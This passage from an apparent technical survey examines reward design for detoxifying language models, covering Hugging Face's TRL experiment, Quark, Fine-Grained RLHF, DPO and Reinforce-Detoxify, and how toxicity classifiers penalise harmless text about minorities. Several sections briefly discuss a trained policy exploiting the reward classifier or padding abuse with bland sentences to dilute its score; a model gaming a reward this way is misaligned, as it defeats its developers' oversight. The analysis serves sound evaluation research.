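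Adding one clearly toxic answer with a neutral probability of 0.1 to the group flattens the advantages from the probability reward again. The three original sentences all get about 0.58, so the threat is encouraged as much as the other two. With logits they get about 0.61, 0.64 and 0.48, so the threat still gets the smallest boost.

*Text Detoxification* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to rewrite toxic sentences without changing their meaning. The reward combines a BERT-based classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic with a measure of semantic similarity. Once all the rewrites in a group are clearly harmless, even modest differences in similarity will outweigh the tiny differences in probability. This suits the task because a harmless rewrite gains nothing by moving further from the original sentence, whereas a raw logit would keep rewarding such changes.

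### What the results can support

Hugging Face tested the models on toxic comments from Wikipedia, a different source from the training prompts. Each model continued 400 comments by 30 tokens, and a classifier scored the continuations. The table gives the mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives a 95% interval for each reduction, assuming the scores are independent samples.

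| Model | Before | After | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.1627 (0.2997) | 0.1148 (0.2506) | 0.048 | 0.010 to 0.086 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.1884 (0.3178) | 0.0916 (0.2104) | 0.097 | 0.059 to 0.134 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.1699 (0.3033) | 0.1510 (0.2798) | 0.019 | −0.022 to 0.059 |

The 2.7B model's toxicity score fell by about half, far more than the random choice of comments would explain. The 29% reduction for the smallest model is probably real too, but its size is very uncertain. The 11% reduction for GPT-J could easily be due to chance. Comparing each original model with its detoxified version comment by comment might narrow these intervals, but the team published only averages.

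The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs. The team kept what it called its best models and noted that larger mini-batches gave better results on the test set. If it used that set to choose among runs, the published reductions are somewhat too large.

The weak result for GPT-J does not show that the reward works badly on large models. To fit the 6-billion-parameter model on one 40-gigabyte graphics card, the team froze some of its layers and shared them with the reference model. They suggested training more layers and using larger mini-batches. They also found the largest models hard to train, because too high a learning rate could make them collapse.

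The team reported no test scores for the probability or the logarithm, so these figures cannot be used to compare the three rewards. They also don't measure whether the models became worse at harmless writing. The team mentioned known biases in toxicity classifiers and advised checking the fairness and diversity of a detoxified model's outputs before using it.

### A Danish classifier for English text

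According to the tutorial, the evaluation used the toxicity metric from Evaluate, another Hugging Face library. By default, that metric uses the same RoBERTa classifier that supplied the reward. If the team kept the default, the table can't show whether the model became less toxic or learned to exploit the classifier.

They seem to have avoided this problem. The evaluation script that younesbelkada published in 2023 as *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* uses a modified copy of the metric to load a different classifier, the Danish da-electra-hatespeech-detection. By default, the copy looks for a label called "offensive", which the Danish classifier has and the RoBERTa one lacks. The copy was probably made because the standard metric stopped with an error when it loaded the Danish classifier, as ybelkada reported in *The example script seems to not work*.

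The "da" in the name stands for Danish, but Hugging Face's team applied the classifier to English. According to DaNLP's *Hate Speech Detection*, the documentation of a toolkit for processing Danish, the classifier is a Danish language model fine-tuned to detect offensive language, using Facebook comments that the broadcaster DR had labelled. Its F1 score for offensive text on a Danish test set was 48.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of offensive texts that the classifier catches with the share of the texts it flags that are offensive.

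In the metric's example code, the RoBERTa classifier scores "she went to the library" at 0.0002 and the "douchebag" sentence at 0.8564, while the Danish classifier scores them at 0.0176 and 0.0203. The Danish classifier therefore barely distinguishes the two sentences. It must react to some English text, because the untrained models averaged 0.16 to 0.19. It may be detecting swearwords that Danish Facebook users borrow from English, though nobody seems to have tested this.

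A noisy test is more likely to hide a real improvement than to create a false one, so the large drop for the 2.7B model is decent evidence that its writing changed in a way a second classifier could detect. But if the Danish classifier mostly detects swearing, the model may only have sworn less, and polite contempt could have become more common without affecting the score.

### The same recipe in 2026

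Researchers have since used this set-up as a test case for selecting training data. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for training samples that harm a policy several rounds later. Their method estimates how the final policy would have differed without each sample, removes the most harmful tenth and repeats the training. They trained GPT-Neo 2.7B on openings with the same toxicity threshold and length, and kept the raw neutral logit as the reward, citing the original implementation. For efficiency, they trained only small matrices added to the model (LoRA), with a KL coefficient of 0.4.

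Liu and colleagues tested on 200 toxic Wikipedia comments and scored the continuations with the Danish classifier, which they said was to guard against reward hacking. They also repeated each method with three random seeds; no such repeats were reported for the original experiment. Their filtering lowered the test scores more than three times as fast as standard training, and more than twice as fast as an earlier method that considers only a sample's effect within its own round.

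All of these methods used the same reward, so the result doesn't show whether a logit is better than a probability. It does suggest that more than one research group can use the raw logit as a workable reward for GPT-Neo 2.7B. The separate classifier makes it less likely that the gains come purely from exploiting the RoBERTa model, but that classifier's ability to recognise abuse in English is doubtful.

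According to the release notes *Major and breaking changes*, TRL's developers have since removed the PPO trainer used in Hugging Face's original example. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation now lists its replacement as experimental. Anyone repeating the comparison of the three rewards would therefore need an old version of the library or a new training loop. They would also need to match the strengths of the rewards, run several seeds of each, and score the outputs with an English classifier not used in training.

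## Ranked rewards and sentence-by-sentence penalties: Quark and Fine-Grained RLHF

Hugging Face's team had to choose between a probability, a logarithm and a logit as the reward. That choice makes no difference in Quark, an algorithm that uses the classifier's scores only to rank texts. Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) keeps the size of the score but spreads it over the sentences of an answer instead of giving it all at the end. Researchers tested both methods on GPT-2 Large with Perspective's toxicity score as the reward.

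### Training on ranked texts

In *Quark* (2022), Lu, Welleck and colleagues replaced the usual reinforcement learning update with a loop of sorting and ordinary language-model training:

1. The model continues each training prompt. The team used 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.
2. Perspective scores the continuations, which go into a pool along with all those from earlier rounds.
3. The algorithm sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into five equal parts, or quantiles.
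4. Each text gets a label from 1 (the most toxic fifth) to 5 (the least toxic fifth). The label is a new token that goes in front of the prompt.
5. The model trains on the labelled texts by learning to predict each continuation from its label and prompt.
6. The model continues the prompts again, this time with label 5 in front, and the loop returns to step 2.

After training, users put label 5 in front of every prompt. In the notation used so far, with $D_k$ for the texts that carry label $k$, step 5 maximises

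$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\Big[\ln\pi(y|x,k)-\beta\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t},k)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the continuation up to token $t$. The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in PPO's objective. It averages over the tokens that the reference model would choose, so it mainly charges the policy for dropping words that the reference model would have used. The exponential formula for the best policy therefore does not apply to Quark.

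Quark needs no critic. Lu and colleagues trained for 8,000 steps with $\beta=0.05$, sampling new texts 16 times. The run took about 100 GPU hours.

The policy also trains on the toxic texts, under label 1, so it learns to write abuse when given that label. The team suggested deleting the parameters of the low labels before releasing a model. However, toxicity fell under every label as training went on.

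### Only the order counts

The toxicity score affects training only through the labels, which depend only on the order of the texts. If $f$ is strictly increasing, sorting by $f(c)$ produces the same order as sorting by $c$, and so the same five groups and the same training. Linear, logarithmic and exponential penalties are therefore interchangeable, as are probabilities and logits, and the penalty strength $\lambda$ has no effect. Perspective's scores do not need to be true probabilities, as long as they rank the texts correctly.

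The shape and strength of the penalty don't affect how answers rank if toxicity is the whole reward, but they can if the reward includes anything else. Suppose one answer has a helpfulness reward of 1 and a toxicity score of 0.6, while another has a helpfulness reward of 0.6 and a toxicity score of 0.3. With $\lambda=1$, the linear penalty gives totals of 0.4 and 0.3, so the first answer ranks higher. The logarithmic penalty gives 0.08 and 0.24, so the second ranks higher. A developer who ranks answers by a combined reward therefore still has to choose the penalty's shape and strength.

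Ranking discards the distance between mild and severe toxicity. Suppose ten texts score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.95. The last two share label 1, although one may be a grumble and the other a threat. The texts that score 0.02 and 0.03 get different labels, even though that gap could easily be noise. Training would be the same if the highest score were 0.50 instead of 0.95.

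Ranking can remove some harmless text entirely. In the earlier example, continuations of "My new neighbour is" were 80% plain, 15% harmless mentions of a gay neighbour that scored 0.3, and 5% abuse. If the pool held only first-round continuations of this prompt, the plain ones would fill labels 2 to 5, and the harmless mentions would share label 1 with the abuse. A policy that learned the labels perfectly, with no KL penalty, would never mention a gay neighbour when conditioned on label 5. This would happen even if the mentions scored 0.01, because they would still rank below the plain continuations.

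Quark's actual pool mixes thousands of prompts, so a sentence that scores 0.3 is also ranked against continuations of far more provocative prompts and may get a better label. The KL penalty protects some of the remaining harmless text. Still, the calculation shows that Quark behaves rather like a step penalty, with the step at the score where the best fifth begins.

A developer could reduce this effect by making the score coarser. A step penalty at 0.5 is not strictly increasing and gives the plain continuations and the harmless mentions the same reward. If the algorithm broke these ties at random, label 5 would contain both kinds in their original proportions, and about 16% of its texts would mention a gay neighbour. Yes/no rewards also create ties under GRPO.

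### How well Quark worked

Lu and colleagues tested the Quark policy on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations of each. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.527 for the original GPT-2 Large, 0.196 for Quark and 0.218 for a model the team trained with PPO. The toxicity probability fell from 52% to 3.5% with Quark and 4.4% with PPO. On story openings from the WritingPrompts dataset, it fell from 61% to 1.8% with Quark and 4.8% with PPO.

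Perspective supplied both the reward and these test scores, so a policy that exploited its errors would have scored well. The team therefore asked people to compare pairs of continuations for 100 randomly chosen prompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, the raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, which suggests that the improvement was real. They judged Quark less toxic than PPO as often as more toxic (12% each), although the paper's summary claims that raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline. On the story openings, they judged Quark less toxic than PPO in 15% of comparisons and more toxic in 8%.

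The raters also found Quark's continuations more relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's (22% to 14%), so the policy had not simply learned to change the subject. In one published sample, the prompt was about why "the Muslims were unable to" do something. GPT-2 continued it with a remark about slaughter, while Quark's continuation stayed on the subject and gave the reason that "they did not have the infrastructure to support a city". A general relevance rating could still miss a drop in harmless text about particular groups.

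The comparison with PPO leaves open whether the distances between scores matter. Quark also differs from PPO in its pool of old texts, its KL term and its lack of a critic, and any of these could have offset a drop in performance caused by ranking. The team did not run enough random seeds to give error bars. A few extreme outputs would also barely change the measures, because toxicity probability counts scores of 0.5 and 0.95 the same and expected maximum toxicity averages over thousands of prompts.

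With shape and strength out of the picture, other settings decide how hard Quark pushes. More quantiles made the best group more selective, which lowered toxicity but slightly worsened the language. A higher KL coefficient improved the language and slightly raised toxicity. The team also tried training only on the best fifth of the pool:

| Training texts | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
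|---|---|---|---|
| All five quantiles | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| Best quantile only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.43 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a larger model, GPT-2 XL; researchers use low values as a rough sign of fluency. The last column divides the number of different two-token sequences by the length of the text, so a low value means repetition. Training on the best texts alone produced the least toxic policy but also by far the most repetitive one, so comparing the two versions on toxicity alone would favor the one that writes worse. The team suspected that this policy had overfitted to the best texts.

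### Splitting one penalty among sentences

A single score at the end of an answer gives the algorithm little help in finding the sentence that caused it. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* therefore calls the classifier after every sentence. Let $c_j$ be the toxicity score of the first $j$ sentences together. The reward for sentence $j$ is the score before it minus the score after it, $c_{j-1}-c_j$, and the algorithm pays it at the sentence's last token. For an answer with $n$ sentences, these rewards add up to

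$$(c_0-c_1)+(c_1-c_2)+\dots+(c_{n-1}-c_n)=c_0-c_n$$

because every score in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The whole-text reward in the same experiment is $1-c_n$. The two totals differ by $1-c_0$, which is the same for every answer, since $c_0$ is the score of an empty text. Taking $c_0$ as 0, the difference is exactly 1.

An invented answer with three sentences shows how this works:

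| Sentence | Score so far | Linear reward | Growing exponential reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The fans were furious with the referee." | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.004 |
| "He is a worthless idiot." | 0.80 | −0.70 | −0.359 |
| "The match ended in a draw." | 0.65 | +0.15 | +0.195 |
| Total | | −0.65 | −0.168 |

The whole-text reward would be 0.35, and the sentence rewards total −0.65, which is 1 less. But with sentence rewards, the insult receives −0.70 where it occurs. With the whole-text reward, the algorithm would need many other answers to learn that the remark about the draw was not what lowered the reward.

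The last column applies the growing exponential penalty with $k=5$ to each score before taking the difference. The values again sum to minus the penalty for the complete text. Developers can therefore choose a penalty's shape and placement separately, although the published experiment used only the linear form.

The third sentence earns a positive reward because it dilutes the insult. A policy could in principle learn to follow abuse with padding, but the whole-text reward creates the same incentive, since it also depends only on the final score. Scoring each sentence separately would remove this incentive, but unlike taking differences, it would make the total reward depend on the number of sentences. If each sentence earned 1 minus its own score, the policy could collect more reward by writing more sentences, and if each sentence only lost its own score, the policy would do best by writing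 fewer.

### The link to potential-based shaping

On their own, the sentence rewards change the best policy, as a toxicity penalty should, even though they look like potential-based shaping in which a text's potential is minus its toxicity score, $\Phi=-c$. Such shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if all finished texts have the same potential, and here a finished text keeps the potential $-c_n$.

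The sentence-level rewards do fit the older definition of shaping, as an addition to the whole-text reward. Here the whole-text reward is $1-c_n$, given at the end of the answer, and the shaping uses $\Phi=-c$ for unfinished texts and $\Phi=0$ for finished ones. Every sentence before the last gets $c_{j-1}-c_j$ from the shaping. The last sentence gets $0-(-c_{n-1})=c_{n-1}$ from the shaping and $1-c_n$ from the whole-text reward, for a total of $1+c_{n-1}-c_n$. The result is the sentence-level scheme with a constant 1 added at the end.

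In theory, then, both rewards have the same best policy if the KL coefficient is the same and the algorithm does not discount later rewards. With discounting, the intermediate scores no longer cancel, and an early insult would lower the total reward more than a late one. Any other advantage of the sentence rewards must come from making learning easier.

### The sentence-level experiment

The researchers trained GPT-2 Large with PPO on RealToxicityPrompts, once with each reward, and used a smaller GPT-2 as the critic. Continuations could be at most 48 tokens long, so most probably contained only two or three sentences. Each reward got 200,000 training episodes, and the published scores average three independent runs. The toxicity column gives expected maximum toxicity with four continuations per prompt instead of 25:

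| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct pairs | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 | 0.931 |
| Whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 | 0.926 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 | 0.932 |

The whole-text reward cut toxicity by about a third, while the sentence rewards cut it by more than half and left perplexity almost unchanged. On the development set, toxicity also fell much faster per training step with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards provide more information, but the training program has to call Perspective once per sentence.

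The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of placement, however. The researchers searched the same range of settings for both rewards and chose settings that gave similar perplexity, which led to a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.3 for the whole-text reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. At the theoretical optimum, a text with a toxicity score of 0.8 keeps about 7% of its original odds relative to a text that scores 0 when $\beta$ is 0.3, but only 0.03% when $\beta$ is 0.1. If both runs had got close to their optimum, the sentence-level policy should therefore have ended up less toxic even if placement had no effect.

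Placing the penalties sentence by sentence probably still helped. The researchers found that lowering the KL coefficient normally reduces toxicity but raises perplexity, yet the sentence-level policy had both the lower coefficient and the lower perplexity on the test set. A plausible reason is that PPO could target the offending sentence and leave the others alone. Testing both rewards at several matched coefficients would show how much of the improvement comes from placement.

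The toxicity results in Fine-Grained RLHF also rest entirely on Perspective, which both supplied the reward and scored the test. People judged the models' answers to factual questions, but not the detoxified text. The human ratings of Quark are therefore better evidence of a real reduction in toxicity, even though the sentence-level experiment was repeated more carefully.

### PPO, Quark and DPO on GPT-2 Large

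*TRACE Back from the Future* (Yidou-Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) reports results for PPO, Quark and DPO (direct preference optimisation) in one table. DPO learns from pairs of texts in which one is marked as better, and needs neither a critic nor new samples from the policy. If a toxicity score decides which text is better, DPO, like Quark, uses only the order of the scores. The table below gives these results and adds the GPT-2 baseline from Lu and colleagues' paper.

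| Model | Published | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct pairs | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 2022 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 2022 | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Quark | 2022 | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2025 | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| DPO | 2025 | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.59 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

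DPO has the lowest toxicity, but the ranking is unreliable because the 2025 team trained the DPO model themselves and copied the PPO and Quark results from the 2022 paper. Pozzobon and colleagues warned against such comparisons because Perspective's scores change when Jigsaw retrains it. The untrained model's expected maximum toxicity differs by 0.142 between the two papers, nearly nine times the gap between Quark and DPO. Relative to the baseline in the same paper, Quark lowered toxicity by 63%, PPO by 59% and DPO by 53%, which puts DPO last. Those percentages aren't strictly comparable either, since the baselines come from different set-ups.

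The perplexities have the same problem. The 2025 paper crosses out all three methods' values because they are lower than GPT-2's 25.57, and treats them, along with the reduced diversity, as a sign of repetitive text. This is convincing for DPO, because its text has fewer distinct word sequences and the entropy of its continuations, a measure of how varied they are, fell from 52.06 to 39.52. But the perplexities of PPO and Quark are low only relative to the 2025 baseline. In the 2022 paper GPT-2 started at 11.31, so both methods raised perplexity, and they reduced diversity only slightly. Perplexity doesn't depend on Perspective, so the two set-ups must also have differed in some other way.

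*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reprints the same three results. Its main table labels toxicity probability as average toxicity, which makes DPO's 2.6% easy to misread.

GPT-2 Large dates from 2019 and has 774 million parameters, far fewer than current chat models. The 2025 team also applied DPO to Gemma 2B, which is newer but still small, and saw a similar pattern, with expected maximum toxicity falling from 0.359 to 0.222 and distinct pairs from 0.86 to 0.74. An OpenAI model used as a judge also rated the DPO text less toxic, slightly less diverse and more fluent than the original. GPT-2 was trained only to continue text, so its results can't show whether ranked or sentence-level rewards would make a chat model refuse harmless requests.

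## Penalties that fall on harmless text about minorities: Reinforce-Detoxify

Toxicity classifiers often give high scores to harmless text that mentions minorities or uses a minority dialect, so a model trained to avoid high scores can learn to avoid this text too. Two research groups measured this effect in 2021 in models detoxified without reinforcement learning. In 2022, a team at Concordia University tried to prevent it in PPO training by improving the classifier that supplies the reward.

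### Dialect and identity after detoxification

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to detoxify GPT-2 Medium. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains the model further on non-toxic comments. PPLM leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation. GeDi combines the model's token probabilities with those of a second, smaller language model. The fourth method samples ten continuations and returns the one with the lowest toxicity score.

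The researchers then measured each model's perplexity on harmless human-written tweets. High perplexity means that the model assigns the tweet a low probability, so it is unlikely to generate similar text. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the dialect associated with white Americans. On tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", it rose by a factor of 4.3.

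They also compared tweets in African-American English with white-aligned English versions of the same tweets. The original GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on the African-American versions, and the ratio grew to almost 400 as they increased GeDi's strength. Since the paired tweets had the same content, a difference in subject can't explain the gap. The methods were trained on news-site comments, so the switch to Twitter probably caused part of the general rise in perplexity.

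Crowdworkers saw a similar pattern in text the models generated. They compared the models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with GPT-2's. They preferred GeDi's continuations to GPT-2's for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African-American English as when it was in the other dialect.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels in the training data. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and toxic comments often name minorities because minorities receive a lot of abuse. A classifier can then learn to treat the dialect or the name as a sign of toxicity.

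### High scores on harmless text

In the same year, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, studied a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters. They tested PPLM, a filter on the model's outputs, and a filter on its training data that removed every document with a Perspective score above a threshold. The data filter resembles a step penalty of unlimited strength, so its results give some idea of what happens when the step moves down to lower scores:

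| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Loss on documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss on documents scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The last tightening removed more than a third of the original documents and lowered toxicity probability by only three points. It also made the model noticeably worse at predicting the most harmless documents, although having less training data may explain some of that.

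The filter raised the loss more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans. It also raised the loss more for tweets in African-American English than for those in white-aligned English. Perspective had scored 27.9% of the African-American tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones. These tweets were not paired, so some of that gap could reflect a real difference in toxicity.

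Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the continuations. Their ratings, like Perspective's scores, were less toxic on average for detoxified models. But the raters considered most of the strongly detoxified models' continuations that scored above 0.75 harmless. One that scored 0.90 described a beer with a hint of fennel pollen. With all three methods combined, only three rated samples scored above 0.75, so the exact share of false alarms is uncertain.

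The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

As a model becomes less toxic, a larger share of its high-scoring texts can therefore be false alarms. If this also happens in reinforcement learning, a penalty that suits the reference model's outputs may be too harsh later in training. Developers could check by having people rate high-scoring samples at several points in training.

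### How a small rise in loss can hide a large bias

Loss is an unreliable measure of over-penalisation. Welbl and colleagues proved that an output filter that accepts every text with probability at least $\varepsilon$ raises the loss per token on an $n$-token text by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$. A filter that rejected nearly all text about actresses could therefore leave the loss almost unchanged.

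The same argument applies to the best policy under a toxicity penalty. If the penalty is the only reward, the rescaling factor $Z$ in the formula for that policy is at most 1, so the loss per token rises by at most

$$\frac{\lambda P(c)}{\beta n}$$

With $\lambda/\beta=5$ and a full penalty of 1, a policy could become up to 148 times less likely to generate a harmless text of 100 tokens. The text's loss would rise by at most 0.05 per token, or about 5% in perplexity. Because perplexity would change so little, developers also need to count how often the policy writes about a group.

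### Training a classifier to recognise identities

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) introduced Reinforce-Detoxify in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. They built its classifier from BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and trained it on six tasks at once. Two of the tasks were to label comments toxic or non-toxic and to identify the type of toxicity, such as a threat or an insult. The other four were to identify any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation that a comment mentioned.

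The comments came from a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million. All six tasks shared the same BERT layers but had separate output layers. Learning to recognise identities was meant to make the classifier less likely to confuse them with toxicity. However, the training doesn't force it to separate the two, and a classifier that is better at detecting the word "Muslim" could also use it more effectively as a sign of toxicity.

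The six-task classifier caught 90% of toxic comments (recall), compared with 71% for a version trained only to detect toxicity. Of the comments it flagged, 89% were toxic (precision), compared with 83% for the other version. These figures imply that false alarms fell from about 14 to 11 for every 100 toxic comments in the test data. Faal and colleagues did not report false alarms separately for comments that mentioned minorities, so the improvement may have come from other comments.

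The researchers labelled a comment toxic if at least half its raters had called it toxic, and non-toxic if none had. They left the comments in between, about 396,000 or 22% of the dataset, out of the toxicity task. The classifier was therefore not trained to score the toxicity of comments on which raters were divided, and its scores for similar text may be poorly calibrated. That would be a problem for a penalty function that penalises middling scores only lightly, because it relies on those scores being accurate.

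### The reward and its drift target

The policy was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts by up to 20 tokens and received the reward

$$R(x,y)=r_{\text{tox}}(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $r_{\text{tox}}$ is the output of the classifier's toxicity task, positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text. A plain probability can't be negative, so the reward must have been a logit or a rescaled probability, but the paper does not specify which. As Hugging Face's experiment suggested, the two can lead to quite different training.

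The algorithm used the reward for the policy's greedy continuation, generated by always picking the most likely token, as the baseline instead of a critic's estimate. It subtracted this baseline from the reward for each sampled continuation, so a sample became more likely only if its reward was higher than the greedy continuation's.

The KL coefficient changed during training. It started at 0.1, and after each update the algorithm compared the policy's divergence from the reference model with a target of 18:

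$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t}{18}-1,\;-0.1,\;0.1\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Here clip limits a value to the range from −0.1 to 0.1, so $\beta$ changes by at most 1% per update. $\beta$ rises when the policy's drift is above the target and falls when it is below.

This rule largely removes the effect of the penalty strength. Doubling $\lambda$ makes the policy drift further, and $\beta$ then rises until the divergence returns to 18. Since the best policy depends only on $\lambda/\beta$, it ends up the same if training lasts long enough. The shape of the reward still matters, because it determines which texts become less likely as the policy drifts.

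A divergence target of 18 also permits far more drift than detoxification requires. Removing a share $q$ of the reference model's outputs, and keeping the rest in proportion, produces a divergence of $-\ln(1-q)$. Surana and colleagues found that 4.2% of GPT-2 continuations of harmless prompts scored above 0.5, and removing these would produce a divergence of 0.04. Removing the toxic continuations of a prompt where they make up 90% would produce 2.3. If the target applies to the complete continuation, as the reward formula suggests, a divergence of 18 would be enough to confine the policy to one 66-millionth of the reference model's outputs.

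While the KL divergence is below its target, the rule keeps lowering $\beta$, which strengthens the toxicity penalty relative to the KL term even if the policy has already stopped generating toxic text. The policy could then also stop generating harmless text with slightly raised toxicity scores. Faal and colleagues did not report the final divergence or $\beta$, so the extent of this effect is unclear.

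Without a KL penalty, the policy stopped producing coherent text. Given a prompt about two Asian girls, it wrote a few words about the government and then repeated "cour" until it reached the token limit.

### Toxicity, fluency and identity groups

Faal and colleagues tested the policy on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts that they had kept out of training. They sampled 20 continuations of each and scored them with Perspective:

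| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.642 | 0.357 | 70.0% | 23.4% |
| DAPT | 0.487 | 0.287 | 45.4% | 13.9% |
| PPLM | 0.606 | 0.426 | 65.7% | 33.7% |
| DExperts | 0.684 | 0.343 | 66.8% | 21.6% |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | 0.174 | 0.118 | 4.0% | 0.5% |

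The reductions for Reinforce-Detoxify are very large, but its advantage over the other methods is less certain because two of them performed suspiciously badly. PPLM made GPT-2 more toxic on non-toxic prompts. DExperts, which favours tokens that are more likely under a model trained on non-toxic text than under one trained on toxic text, barely reduced toxicity. When Surana and colleagues ran DExperts on the same size of GPT-2, no continuation in their sample from RealToxicityPrompts scored above 0.5. They drew only one continuation per prompt, which makes high scores rarer, but the difference still suggests a problem with the earlier paper's DExperts baseline.

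To test the policy on different groups, Faal and colleagues used BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia. The perplexity columns measure the fluency of the models' own continuations:

| Prompts about | Toxicity probability, GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, Reinforce-Detoxify | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, Reinforce-Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.5% | 2.2% | 71.2 | 77.7 |
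| Men | 43.4% | 2.0% | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 2.0% | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religion | 45.3% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 95.1 |

GPT-2 produced continuations with high toxicity scores more often for prompts about African Americans than for those about European Americans, and Reinforce-Detoxify removed that gap. Its fluency changed little except on prompts about religion, where perplexity rose by a third. The researchers combined seven belief groups, including Muslims, Christians and atheists, into one religion category, so it is unclear whether one of them caused the rise. The paper's claim that Reinforce-Detoxify has lower perplexity than DAPT for every group is wrong for men and religion, according to its own results.

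These tests don't measure the harm that Xu and colleagues found. A policy could produce fluent text with low toxicity even if it could no longer write about a minority, for example by continuing every sentence about a Muslim politician with a bland remark about a budget meeting. Faal and colleagues could have tested for this more directly by measuring perplexity on human-written tweets, as Xu and colleagues did, or by asking people whether the continuations stay on topic. They did neither, and they didn't test dialects.

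They also never trained a policy with the simpler, single-task classifier as the reward, so the low scores may come from PPO in general rather than from the identity tasks. Perspective, which scored the results, is a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward, so it is less likely that the policy merely exploited the reward classifier. But Jigsaw created both Perspective and the dataset behind the reward classifier, so they may well share blind spots, and no human raters checked the results.

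### What a penalty's shape can repair

A penalty that rises slowly at first can protect harmless text with middling scores, like the mentions of a gay neighbour in the earlier example. Welbl and colleagues stress that a middling Perspective score means the classifier is uncertain rather than that the text is mildly toxic, which is a reason to penalise such text lightly.

The tweets in African-American English had an average toxicity score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for those in white-aligned English. If two harmless tweets have these scores, and each penalty is set so that a text scoring 0.9 keeps 1.1% of its original weight, the linear penalty lowers the odds of the tweet in African-American English, relative to the other, by 39%. The growing exponential with $k=5$ lowers them by only 11%.

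A gentle start doesn't help harmless text that scores high, such as the beer description at 0.90. More generally, no penalty can separate toxic from harmless text better than the classifier's scores do. Let $m(c)=e^{-\lambda P(c)/\beta}$ be the share of its original weight that a text with score $c$ keeps. If the penalty never falls as the score rises, $m$ never rises, and it equals an average of simple cut-offs:

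$$m(c)=\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[\,m(c)>u\,]\,du$$

For each value of $u$, the term inside the integral is 1 for texts below some score and 0 for the rest. The shares of harmless and toxic text that a penalty keeps are therefore averages of the shares that a series of cut-offs would keep. If every cut-off removes the same share of harmless text as of toxic text, so will every penalty that increases with the score.

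Some classifiers are close to chance at separating hateful from harmless text when the text is difficult. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared scores for hateful statements without slurs or swearing with scores for harmless look-alikes, such as replies that quote hate to reject it. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. In English, a recent open toxicity classifier reached 0.52, while individual human annotators achieved 0.99 on a comparable measure.

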